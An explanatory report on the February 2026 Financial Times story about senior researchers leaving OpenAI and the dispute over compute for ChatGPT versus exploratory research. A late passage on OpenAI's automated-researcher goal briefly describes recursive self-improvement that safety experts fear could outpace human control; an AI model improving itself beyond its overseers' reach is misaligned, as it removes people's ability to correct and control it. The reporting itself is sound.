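# The senior departures from OpenAI reported in February 2026 and the dispute over ChatGPT and long-term research

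## What the Financial Times reported, and the company it described

On 3 February 2026 the Financial Times (FT) reported that OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, was putting improvements to ChatGPT ahead of long-term research, and that senior staff had left because of it. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, by Cristina Criddle, also ran under licence in The Irish Times. Ten current and former employees told Criddle that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to large language models, the kind of AI system on which ChatGPT runs. Criddle named three people who had left over the change: Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research; Andrea Vallone, who led research on how OpenAI's models should behave with users; and Tom Cunningham, an economist. OpenAI disputed the account, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that long-term research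 still took most of the company's computing power and investment.

### Who spoke on the record

Few of the article's sources gave their names. Two who did were Chen and Jenny Xiao, a former OpenAI researcher who is now a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital. Xiao told the FT that OpenAI's real advantage had moved from its research to the habits of its hundreds of millions of users. Her view as an investor fits the idea that OpenAI's priorities had changed, but it isn't evidence about how the company treated its researchers. The third named source is Tworek, whose words come from a farewell memo that soon became public. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* quotes him as wanting to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

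Everything else about life inside the company comes from unnamed people, and the number of sources varies by claim. "Multiple people" told the FT that researchers outside language models were often refused the computing power they requested, or got too little to test an idea properly. People familiar with the matter said that the teams behind Sora and DALL-E, OpenAI's video and image generators, felt neglected. Only one person said that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the past year. People close to Tworek described a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, over resources, and two people spoke about Vallone's exit.

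Anonymity is normal in reporting on a private company, where employees can lose their jobs for talking to the press, and ten people are harder to dismiss than one with a grudge. But Criddle did not say how many of the ten had already left or which teams they came from. A researcher whose project lost out would probably describe the same decision differently from a colleague on the main language-model team. Not all of the unnamed sources complained. One credited OpenAI with "really big gains" from treating language models as an engineering problem, but said that original research had become hard to do. A former employee said that a race this expensive often requires a company to concentrate on what it does best.

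The article's weakest claim is that the strategy led to the departures. Criddle cited the ten employees as the source for the shift of resources, but not for the statement that Tworek, Vallone and Cunningham left because of it. Details later in the article describe three rather different grievances: a refused research programme, an unmanageable job and a worry about impartiality. Chen did not address the departures in the statement the FT printed, and nobody on either side gave a figure for how much computing power had moved.

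### The three departures

All three exits had been reported before February. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*, from November 2025, repeated a report in the technology magazine WIRED that Vallone would leave at the end of the year. Cunningham's resignation was public by mid-December, when eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarised another WIRED story. Wang's *OpenAI loses key research leader Jerry Tworek after seven-year tenure* reported on 7 January 2026 that Tworek had told colleagues in the memo and then posted on X. Criddle added a link between the three exits and a single change of strategy, and found employees who would describe that change from the inside.

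Their next jobs suggest what each of them wanted to work on. Cunningham is now on the technical staff of METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, according to METR's profile *Tom Cunningham*. Vallone went to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest rivals, to work on the risks that AI models pose, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Tworek started a company to look for new learning methods and model designs, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*.

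| Person | Post at OpenAI | Left OpenAI | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Cunningham | Economist on the Economic Research team | September 2025 | METR |
| Andrea Vallone | Founder and head of the Model Policy research team | End of 2025 | Anthropic (from January 2026) |
| Jerry Tworek | Vice-president of research; led work on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer | January 2026 | Core Automation, Tworek's own AI lab |

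Only Tworek left in early 2026, although all three departures are sometimes dated to then. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT. By then Cunningham had already left and Vallone's departure was public, so the code red cannot explain either decision, but a longer and quieter shift in priorities still might.

More senior people left OpenAI later in 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that three executives announced their exits on the same day in April, while OpenAI was closing side projects ahead of a possible stock-market listing. Fortune (2026) listed several more departures over the summer, including the heads of safety and of enterprise sales. These roles differ enough that a single explanation may not account for why people leave OpenAI.

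### From research lab to product company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation whose backers promised $1 billion. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) quotes its founding announcement, which set the aim of advancing AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Any advances were to be public. OpenAI still had only around 30 employees when Tworek joined in 2019, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*.

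Microsoft began investing that year and eventually put in billions of dollars. In 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview", a trial to see how people would use it. By the time of the FT article, about 800 million people were using it.

The $500 billion valuation that Criddle cited dates from October 2025. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX*, reported that current and former employees had sold about $6.6 billion of their shares to investors at that valuation. An earlier funding round in 2025 had valued the company at $300 billion. Proceeds from such a sale go to the sellers, so it raised no money for chips or research. OpenAI, which had yet to make a profit, would still have to justify the higher valuation.

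Later that month OpenAI finished reorganising itself. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that has a stated public purpose alongside its duty to shareholders. Microsoft received a 27% stake worth around $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The original nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and held shares worth about $130 billion, as the board's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone*. A charity therefore still legally governs OpenAI, although its investors expect a return.

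In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), put annualised revenue (the current rate of income, scaled up to a full year) at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. The $500 billion valuation is close to 25 years of revenue at the 2025 rate, so the buyers were betting on a lot more growth. OpenAI's revenue comes from subscriptions, fees that developers and businesses pay to build on its models, and, more recently, advertising and shopping inside ChatGPT.

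Friar called OpenAI "a research and deployment company" and named practical adoption as its focus for 2026. This was quite different from how OpenAI described itself in 2015, but Friar did not present it as a retreat from research. Friar argued that more computing power makes better models possible, better models attract more users, and those users bring in revenue that pays for more computing power and the research that depends on it. On this view, ChatGPT makes expensive research affordable. The employees who spoke to the FT described working in parts of the company that the money did not seem to reach.

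### Compute, and why teams compete for it

Most of the dispute is about compute, the computing power that companies use to develop and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Friar called it "the scarcest resource in AI". OpenAI measures its supply in gigawatts of electrical power, and by Friar's figures it grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025.

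A large language model is trained to predict text. Given a passage from an enormous collection of writing, the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of stored numbers that determine its output, to make the actual continuation more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can write essays and computer code. Developers then train it further, for example on people's ratings of its answers or on problems with solutions that a computer can check, until it works as an assistant.

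Inference is running the trained model to answer users. The model produces an answer piece by piece, and each piece requires another pass through its parameters. One reply takes little compute, but replies to hundreds of millions of users take a lot. A reasoning model uses more compute per question because it writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

Research compute is everything spent on developing models rather than serving them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at around $5 billion. Only about 10% of that went to final training runs, which produce the versions of models that the company releases and are the part of research compute that outsiders usually picture. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.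 The research group Epoch AI put spending on inference, or serving models, at $1.8 billion in the same year, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors.

A project can count as research without being long-term in the ordinary sense. An experiment meant to make the next version of ChatGPT better at arithmetic uses research compute, and so does an attempt to develop a learning method that may not work. The FT's sources were worried about the second kind, exploratory research, which pursues ideas that have an uncertain payoff and that the next product does not need. OpenAI's leaders, however, regard progress in language models as a long-term scientific programme in its own right. Chen may therefore have been right about where most of the compute went, and the employees may also have been right about how hard it had become to get any for an unfashionable idea.

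Teams compete for compute because a chip running one job is not available for another. OpenAI also cannot fix a shortage quickly by buying more. Friar explained that securing compute takes commitments made years in advance, and that user demand sometimes exceeds capacity. The total is still growing fast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. With that much growth, compute can be "reallocated" so that a team's share shrinks while the amount it receives stays the same or even rises. The FT's sources gave neither shares nor amounts.

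Small compute allocations are especially frustrating in AI research because new methods have to be tested at increasing scale. Suppose a team has a method that might let a model keep learning after its training ends. The team tries it on a small model first, because that takes less compute. A good result proves little, since many methods that help small models stop helping as the models grow. The team therefore has to repeat the test on larger and larger models, each time training a comparison model by the standard method, and the compute required rises steeply at each step. If the compute runs out after the small test, the team won't know whether the method works at scale, so it can't learn from a failure or show a success to the people who allocate compute. Researchers working on established language models have an advantage in competing for compute, because they can point to a long record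 of gains from scale and to a product that would use their results.

Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits". The FT noted that other large technology companies have similar arrangements, so the need to apply is not a sign that a lab is turning away from research. The employees objected to the pattern of decisions on these requests. One former senior employee recalled feeling like a "second-class citizen" next to the projects that were the company's main bets.

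The employees say OpenAI deprived exploratory research of resources to improve ChatGPT, and that good people left as a result. Chen says long-term research remains the company's largest use of compute, and that putting models in front of users makes the science better. Some former employees take a middle view, that competition from Google and Anthropic left OpenAI little choice. Judging between these accounts requires knowing how OpenAI divides its compute, what happened to the Sora and DALL-E teams, whether language models deserved so large a bet, and whether Tworek, Vallone and Cunningham would have stayed had OpenAI chosen differently.

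## Jerry Tworek's case: exploratory research had become hard to do at OpenAI

Jerry Tworek complains that OpenAI became too cautious to be a good place for exploratory research. He doesn't claim that OpenAI stopped doing research, but he thinks a company that must keep releasing a better model than its rivals puts its people and chips into methods that already work. The unnamed employees who spoke to the FT add that researchers who wanted to try something else couldn't get the computing power. One of Tworek's unusual ideas became a central part of OpenAI's business, so the company can't easily dismiss him as someone whose unusual ideas never worked.

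### A long shot that paid off

Tworek studied mathematics at the University of Warsaw and worked in quantitative finance before joining OpenAI in 2019, according to *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化* (许), a Chinese account of an interview he gave later in 2026. At OpenAI he worked on training robots with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher next time. Panda (2026) reported in *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years* that he also led research on Codex, the code-writing model behind GitHub's Copilot programming assistant, and became vice-president of research in 2022. He contributed to GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and his last team built reasoning models, including o1 and o3.

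The work that led to o1 began as exploratory research. Tworek told his interviewer that at a staff meeting in early 2019, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had described the plan to train a huge model on all the available data and then improve it with reinforcement learning. For a long time the attempts brought no large gains. Then an experiment showed faint signs of working. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Tworek that the company now had chips for the project and asked whether the team could make the result bigger. Tworek recalled that the team tripled its efforts and that good results then gave the project momentum.

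Both sides of the dispute can cite this story. OpenAI's leaders backed an idea that had produced little for years, which shows some patience for long shots. But the idea also needed a senior colleague's approval at the right moment. Without those chips, Tworek's team might have had only a promising small experiment. As 许 describes the general problem, a lab short of compute has to decide whether the results or the chips should come first.

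### The memo and the interview

Tworek announced his resignation on 5 January 2026. His farewell memo was friendlier than the phrase most reports quoted. After mentioning "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", he went on in the same sentence to call the company "a special company and a special place in world", according to Inshorts' *OpenAI's RL VP quits to do research*. The Decoder read the first half of the sentence as a dig at Sam Altman's focus on products and revenue. That may be right, but Tworek mentioned neither there. Research can also be hard to do because there aren't enough chips or willing colleagues, or because the people in charge think it will fail.

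He gave a fuller explanation in an episode of the technology podcast Core Memory released on 22 January. According to the summary of the episode, *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), Tworek had found it hard to keep doing high-risk work as OpenAI grew more conservative, and he thought the large AI companies as a whole had also become more conservative. The episode came out twelve days before the FT article, so he wasn't reacting to Criddle's reporting.

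Much of Tworek's argument concerns the race for the best model. Users can switch to a rival's chatbot at any time, so a lab has to keep showing that its model is among the strongest. This makes slow projects unattractive even to people who believe in them. If a lab aims to have the best model every quarter, a two-year project will contribute nothing for about eight quarters, and it may never contribute anything.

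According to The Decoder, Tworek said that labs have to keep demonstrating their strength partly to justify what they spend on chips. The chips cost the same whether an experiment succeeds or fails, and an executive can defend a small, predictable improvement more easily than a project that will probably fail. *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), an unsigned summary from Stellar Moments, covers another podcast interview he gave a week after the Core Memory episode. In that interview, he compared the cost of a machine-learning experiment to that of a Hollywood film and argued that it takes courage to propose something different at that price.

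OpenAI's organisation chart was a more ordinary obstacle. When Tworek joined OpenAI, it was small and he could move from one line of research to another. By the time he left, it had thousands of employees, and its research teams had fixed areas of responsibility. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek* (2026), an unsigned summary of the Core Memory interview, reports that he cited the idea, familiar to software developers, that companies end up "shipping" their organisation charts, meaning that a product has the same divisions as the company that made it.

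Continual learning, the subject Tworek most wanted to pursue, is one problem that crosses those divisions. A continual-learning model would keep learning after its training ended, without losing what it had already learned. Building one might require a new model design, a new training method and a new way of running the model for users, because its parameters would keep changing. A lab that gives each of those jobs to a separate team may have nobody responsible for the whole problem. Tworek has organised his own company, Core Automation, to avoid this. Its specialists in model design, optimisation and systems engineering work in one team, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), an account of a joint interview with Tworek and his co-founder, Rohan Anil, who previously helped lead the initial training of Google's Gemini models.

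Tworek argued that high pay makes researchers take fewer risks, even though wealth might be expected to leave them freer to fail. Pay in AI is "pretty crazy these days", he said, and people with that much to lose choose projects that will produce a result soon. The Core Memory summary adds that researchers fear a bad performance review. The Decoder noted a change that might help a little: OpenAI had reportedly dropped a holding period for new employees' shares, so newcomers would have less reason to worry about losing them. But the change would not protect anyone from a bad review or provide more chips. This is the hardest of Tworek's reasons to check, because it concerns projects that people never proposed.

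According to Tworek, all this leads labs to copy one another. He said that the industry committed itself about six years ago to the Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models, and has been enlarging it ever since. The leading models are now so similar that most users can't tell them apart. Tworek doesn't deny that the approach works or that the Transformer could still improve, but he objects that a researcher who wants to work outside the mainstream of machine learning has almost nowhere to go.

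Tworek named some exceptions. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, and the programmer John Carmack's AI start-up are both looking for different approaches, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that the present kind of language model is a dead end. But the new labs don't have access to vast computing clusters, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in a January article on staff leaving the start-up Thinking Machines. Tworek suspects that continual learning remains unsolved because it needs research at a scale that only a handful of well-funded labs can afford, and those labs have been busy with other things. If he is right, the researchers with the most freedom to work on the problem lack the chips to do so.

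Tworek later became more hopeful about working outside the large labs. In the interview that 许 reported, he said that AI coding agents had made it much cheaper to write the software for an untested model design. This removes one of the costs that used to stop people from trying. The agents help less later, when a design has worked on a small model and the team needs many chips to test it on a large one.

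### How much of this is about OpenAI?

Tworek spent nearly seven years at OpenAI, held a senior post and saw it grow from a small laboratory into a large company. He is the best available witness to how that growth affected his own work. He knows the other labs only as a well-informed outsider, since he came to OpenAI from finance and stayed until 2026. He may have learned something about Google from his co-founder, who worked there, but his claim that all the large labs have become alike rests mainly on what they release.

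If the claim is correct, it weakens the case against OpenAI in particular. Google and Anthropic also compete for the best model and pay for expensive chips and researchers. The argument about chip costs and pay doesn't depend on ChatGPT. The FT's sources describe OpenAI's leadership choosing to favour one product, while Tworek mostly describes pressures that would act on any leadership in the same position. Both accounts could be true, but a reader who accepts Tworek's has less reason to blame Altman.

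Tworek did address ChatGPT directly in the Core Memory interview when he was asked about advertising in the chatbot. He replied, "It's a business strategy, and I work on training models." The Decoder treated this as support for rumours of a rift between research and product development, but it is weak support, because a researcher with no complaint might give the same answer.

In the second interview, Tworek gave an economic explanation for the labs' similarity. He said commercial airliners look alike because every manufacturer faces the same costs and customers, and AI labs likewise need the best model at the lowest price. Stellar Moments describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose two labs could each spend a fifth of their compute on new model designs. If both do, neither loses ground and the field learns more. But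 if only one does, the other can put all its compute into its next release and take some of the first lab's customers. Each lab therefore has a reason to hold back, whatever the other does.

Labs still have a reason to do exploratory research, though. Tworek said that a lab that makes a breakthrough first can gain a powerful lead, and he credited OpenAI's position to its early start with language models and large-scale reinforcement learning. But nobody knows how valuable an idea is until someone tries it.

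Another of Tworek's opinions is hard to reconcile with his case. Asked why Anthropic had done so well with models that write code, he credited its success almost entirely to focus. OpenAI, he said, had lost its focus on coding for quite a while as it concentrated on its consumer product, and was now working hard to win back customers. He thought that companies are generally bad at doing several hard things at once. By that standard, OpenAI was following his advice if it turned down a new research programme. He could answer that a company needs focus to compete now and exploration to compete later, but one with a limited supply of chips would still have to choose between them. His example also concerned ground lost in coding, another commercial market, rather than a missed scientific discovery.

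### The refused requests

In interviews, Tworek explained why a large lab might turn down unusual projects. The FT's sources say that in the months before February 2026, OpenAI often rejected such projects when they fell outside language models, or gave them too little compute to validate an idea. Getting only enough compute for a small-scale test can be nearly as bad as being refused.

One source's report of project closures fits this complaint, as does the video and image teams' feeling of neglect. Others said teams had been reorganised around the chatbot. The former senior employee who felt like a "second-class citizen" said the leadership had "some willingness" in theory to support other research, but getting resources for it "was made really difficult". Another source said the work became "increasingly political" for people outside the central teams.

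Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had already confirmed part of this in an interview from 1 December, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). He said that the hardest decisions in his job concern projects "that we just can't fund right now". He added that good leadership meant making the priorities clear, and that other work had to be "clearly number two". He also joked that researchers are very creative in the "backroom deals" they attempt in order to get chips. Although Chen was defending the system that the former employee complained about, "clearly number two" is close in meaning to "second-class citizen".

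Neither side denies that OpenAI refuses some requests and ranks some research below the rest. This proves little by itself, because chips are scarce and any lab has to refuse some requests. The employees made a stronger claim, that OpenAI mainly refused people working outside language models and that such refusals had become common in recent months. Checking this would require knowing how many requests each field made, how many OpenAI approved and how large the grants were, for 2025 and for an earlier year. Criddle's sources gave no such numbers and may not have had them, since a researcher usually knows only about their own requests and those of a few colleagues.

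Chen's reply to the FT doesn't settle the matter either. He said OpenAI had "hundreds of bottom-up projects" exploring long-term questions. But the complaint was partly about the size of the grants, and a count of projects would include any that had too few chips to test an idea properly.

### The stand-off with Jakub Pachocki

According to the FT, people close to Tworek said that he asked for more computing power and staff for his work on continual learning, and that OpenAI's leadership refused. The dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki, who, according to people familiar with it, disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising. Pachocki and Chen regularly rank OpenAI's research projects together and express the ranking partly through the compute they assign, so Tworek was at odds with one of the two people whose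 support he most needed.

Tworek was a vice-president who had helped develop o1. If he couldn't get the resources for an unfashionable idea, a junior researcher with an equally unfashionable one probably had little chance. This is the best reason to treat his experience as evidence about OpenAI in general.

But his request may have been very different from a junior researcher's. He wanted staff as well as chips, which suggests a research programme rather than a single test, and the FT did not report how much he asked for. If Pachocki refused because he thought the science was wrong, he was doing a chief scientist's job. Such a decision could badly disappoint Tworek and still have nothing to do with ChatGPT. It looks like part of a wider policy mainly because other employees also described refusals, but their accounts gave no figures.

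The evidence for the stand-off is also second-hand. Tworek's friends or close colleagues would naturally give his version of it. Criddle heard Pachocki's reasons from people familiar with the dispute, so her account is not entirely one-sided, but the FT printed no comment from Pachocki himself. When the podcast hosts asked Tworek about specific problems at OpenAI, he suggested only that departures are sometimes a symptom of deeper trouble.

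His later comments come closer to what the employees described. In the interview that 许 reported, Tworek explained why nobody had replaced the Transformer. A new design was hard to program, and even if it worked on a small model, the researcher still had to get approval for a large amount of compute and find a team to help. Many ideas got no further than that. He was talking about the field in general, not specifically about his own project. In the same interview he praised Pachocki for giving the reasoning team its chips when the evidence for o1 was still weak. The two may still have quarrelled later, but the praise is evidence that Pachocki was sometimes willing to back a risky idea.

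## OpenAI's case: work on language models is its long-term research

Pachocki's support for o1 also strengthens OpenAI's reply to the FT. Its leaders say the company never gave up long-term research to work on ChatGPT, because most of that research is on language models and ChatGPT is one result of it.

Pachocki and Chen held this view before the dispute became public. In September 2025, before Altman's code red and Tworek's resignation, they appeared on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z. They discussed how to protect fundamental research inside a product company, according to the summary of the episode, *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

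### Chen's statement to the FT

In his reply, which ran to two sentences in The Irish Times, Chen said that "long-term, foundational research" still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment". He didn't say whether "our compute" meant every chip OpenAI uses, including those that answer ChatGPT users, or only research compute. Giving long-term research a majority of all compute would be a remarkable commitment for a company with 800 million users, and much harder than giving it a majority of research compute. Chen also said that long-term research "continues" to have the larger share, which rules out a fall below half. His statement would still be true if the share had fallen from 80% to 55%, which could leave many researchers short of chips.

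Two months earlier, in the Core Memory interview released on 1 December 2025, he had made a different comparison. He said most people might be surprised that OpenAI puts more compute into exploration than into "training the actual artifact", meaning the model itself. This is easy to believe, because Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of research compute in 2024. At that share, exploration would need little more than a tenth to exceed final training, so the December claim could be true even if the February one were false.

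In the December interview, recorded a few days after Google released Gemini 3, the host asked Chen how OpenAI could avoid reacting to its rivals. Chen replied that a lab can always release a small update that puts it ahead for a few weeks or months, but that this isn't a sustainable way to do research. He thought finding the next "paradigm", or basic method for making models more capable, mattered far more. He said the lab that finds it can shape its development and will understand the related ideas first. Chen called OpenAI "a pure AI research company" at its core and said a company that wins at research will find it easy to make money.

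His February statement also mentioned "hundreds of bottom-up projects", meaning projects that researchers propose themselves. He explained how these work in a June episode of the Latent Space podcast, *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026). He said research managers have usually been outstanding researchers, so their teams take their enthusiasms seriously, but a researcher can also change the leaders' minds with "cold hard evidence". He added that many ideas that nobody senior was promoting have become core parts of OpenAI's research plan, though he didn't name any.

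Chen also described how such projects get compute. Each of OpenAI's research divisions contributes about three to five bets to the main plan, and those bets get large blocks of compute. Managers also receive flexible pools of compute for ideas they believe in. A researcher with an unusual idea can therefore sometimes get compute without Chen's approval, if a manager has some to spare. Chen added that OpenAI was trying to be somewhat more directive about compute. That fits what the FT's sources said about the months before February, although he was speaking in June and presented the change as a way to focus.

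### How deployment could help research

Chen told the FT that releasing models to the public improves OpenAI's science by "accelerating feedback, learning loops and rigour". He gave more detail in his June interview. AI developers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. The best-known benchmarks have become too easy, and a lab can raise its score by training on very similar problems, which Chen called "benchmaxing". A model trained this way may be no better at anything else. When many people use a model for their own work, its developers can see where it fails and how long a task it can handle.

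This is a good argument, but it applies best to models that already have users. A new design that works only at small scale has no users to report its mistakes, and neither does a half-finished method for continual learning. Deployment therefore helps research closest to a product most, and it can improve that research without helping the projects that the FT's sources said were short of compute.

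OpenAI also uses its own products to do research. Codex is now the name of its coding agent, which writes and runs software with limited supervision. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its compute supply had also grown a lot. The Information quoted Chen predicting that researchers would soon spend as much on Codex as OpenAI spends on hiring them.

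So a better commercial coding agent can speed up all kinds of research, including work on unfashionable ideas. But the FT's sources complained about the priority given to ChatGPT, and Pachocki has said that coding products were a secondary concern on the product side for some time. Nobody at OpenAI has given comparable evidence that improving the chatbot speeds up research.

### The unpopular bet on reasoning

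Reasoning models are Chen's main example of OpenAI's patience. Before them, labs improved language models through pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which turns it into a useful assistant. Both were working well, and Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI's bet on reasoning was very unpopular when the company made it, more than two years before the interview. In June he recalled colleagues asking, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?"

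Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates the turning point to mid-2023, when a project known as "RLSlow" produced the first results that made the team confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. ChatGPT was less than a year old and growing quickly, and OpenAI could have concentrated entirely on scaling up its existing method. Chen credits Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever and others with the conviction to do something else, and says it still took a lot of steering to persuade the whole company.

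Reasoning research shows that work on language models can be exploratory. Its payoff was uncertain, and OpenAI could have released its next chatbot without it. A definition of exploratory research that excluded work on language models would leave out one of the field's most important recent discoveries.

The example is weaker evidence about OpenAI in early 2026, though. The company made the bet in 2023, when it was smaller and faced less competition, while the FT's sources were describing the months before February 2026. Chen's account also supports part of Tworek's, because even in 2023 colleagues objected to leaving a method that worked, and the project needed powerful supporters. A similarly unpopular bet from 2025 would strengthen Chen's reply, but outsiders might not hear of one until it had succeeded.

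### Pachocki on reserved compute

Pachocki gave the fullest explanation of OpenAI's priorities on 9 April 2026, on Redpoint Ventures' AI podcast *Unsupervised Learning with Jacob Effron*. According to the transcript, *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), Effron asked how OpenAI divides compute between its established methods and unrelated experiments. Pachocki said the company had begun to "explicitly budget a large chunk of our compute to the most scalable methods", those he thinks do most to make models more intelligent in general. A method is scalable if it keeps producing better results as it gets more compute.

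He admitted that this isn't always the most efficient use of chips, because a little of that compute could speed up many other projects. That is also why he wants a fixed budget. Suppose a large experiment needs 10,000 chips and a small team asks to borrow 50. Agreeing seems sensible, because the loan would barely slow the experiment and might double the team's speed. But if 100 teams borrow 50 chips each, the experiment loses half its chips. Reserving compute in advance prevents individually reasonable loans from adding up to a loss that nobody wanted.

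It also means that OpenAI will turn down some requests that deserve approval on their merits. *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, Chiang's summary of the interview, says that OpenAI has to "deliberately give things up". Pachocki himself spoke only of inefficiency, but the policy clearly has that effect. Chiang also mistakenly wrote that OpenAI was reserving the compute for its "core product line". Pachocki had been talking about methods for improving general intelligence, but the two are easy to confuse because the same language models serve both purposes.

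Pachocki later wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with additional focus, but had chosen not to prioritise this because automating AI research seemed more urgent. A mathematics project would also have used language models, so working on them doesn't guarantee a project OpenAI's support.

To decide how much priority a method should get, Pachocki looks at the evidence and asks whether OpenAI understands the method, expects it to scale and can build on it later. These are sensible questions to ask before committing thousands of chips, but a good new idea could fail them only because nobody has had the compute to try it at a large enough scale.

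In the same interview Pachocki rejected the idea that ChatGPT drives OpenAI's research. He said the 2023 version of ChatGPT did not represent everything the technology made possible, and that most research had been aimed at what would come later. This work had increasingly "decoupled from our short-term product strategies", he said. He described OpenAI's recent reorganisation as a change on the product side, meant to get the results of that research to users. If he is right, researchers who were refused chips probably lost them to future language models, and the FT would be wrong to attribute the refusals to the current chatbot.

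However, Pachocki also described a change that makes research and product harder to separate. He said that the head of a research organisation normally tries not to worry too much about a model's immediate quality, but that the current model's quality was about to become an important factor in how fast research moves, because models now help with research. A short-term improvement can therefore count as an investment in long-term research. That may well be true, but it also gives OpenAI a scientific reason for almost any work that improves the next model. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, The Transcript Desk's more readable edit of the same conversation, also includes his remark that OpenAI still had a lot of fundamental work to do and wasn't trying to finish every project as quickly as possible.

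### The automated researcher

Chen ended his statement to the FT by saying that OpenAI had never been more confident in its "long-term research roadmap towards an automated researcher", meaning an AI system that can carry out AI research. Altman and Pachocki set dates for this in a livestream in October 2025. According to The Decoder, they aimed for a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and one that could run its own research projects by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported that Altman preferred setting a defined goal with a date to arguing over the meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work.

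OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do well-specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Pachocki told Effron that the intern and the full researcher differ in how long they can work mostly on their own and how exact their instructions must be. A person might give the intern a particular idea for improving a model and have it run the test, while the full researcher could start from a request as vague as "improve the model" and work out what to try. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its deadline for the intern, and it has not changed its deadline for the full researcher.

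The plan has several features of long-term research. When OpenAI announced it, the final deadline was more than two years away, while the company was trying to have the best model every few months. Success was also uncertain. "We may totally fail at this goal," Altman said, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. An automated researcher would also have uses beyond ChatGPT. OpenAI hopes it would lower the cost of advanced AI and help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

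OpenAI could also argue that concentrating on one project now, an automated researcher, is the quickest way to a wide range of research. If such a system can test ideas cheaply, it might eventually explore many of the neglected ones, including new model designs. This argument depends on the project succeeding. The system would also still need chips for its experiments, and the people in charge would have to let it use them on ideas they had previously turned down.

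The goal carries risks that ordinary research does not. An AI system that improves AI could help build a better version of itself, which could then do the same, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear this process could move faster than people can control it, and that OpenAI admits it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely. Pachocki has written that greatly speeding up AI research may not be the right choice for the field as a whole. He says OpenAI pursues the goal because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

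Pachocki expects the automated researcher to develop gradually from Codex, an OpenAI product, with each version working for longer and needing less supervision. Customers will pay for those improvements along the way. The goal is still long-term, but OpenAI can pursue it without choosing between science and sales, as it would have to for a project that was far from yielding a product.

### What counts as long-term research

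OpenAI's case depends on treating work to improve language models as foundational research. Pachocki justifies this by arguing that AI has become more capable mainly because developers have used more computing power. He regards new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling", since researchers with more compute tend to find more of them. He also describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

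Chen relies on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as developers increase their size, data and compute. He says these laws have held across almost ten orders of magnitude, or a factor of nearly ten billion. People have often predicted that some obstacle would end the trend, but Chen says better engineering or a new idea has overcome it each time. This is also why he won't rank research above engineering. He told Core Memory that a lab that does so has "completely already lost the game", because a big model depends on many small gains in speed and numerical accuracy. One of the FT's sources complained that OpenAI treats language models as an engineering problem. Chen would probably agree that it does, but see nothing wrong with that.

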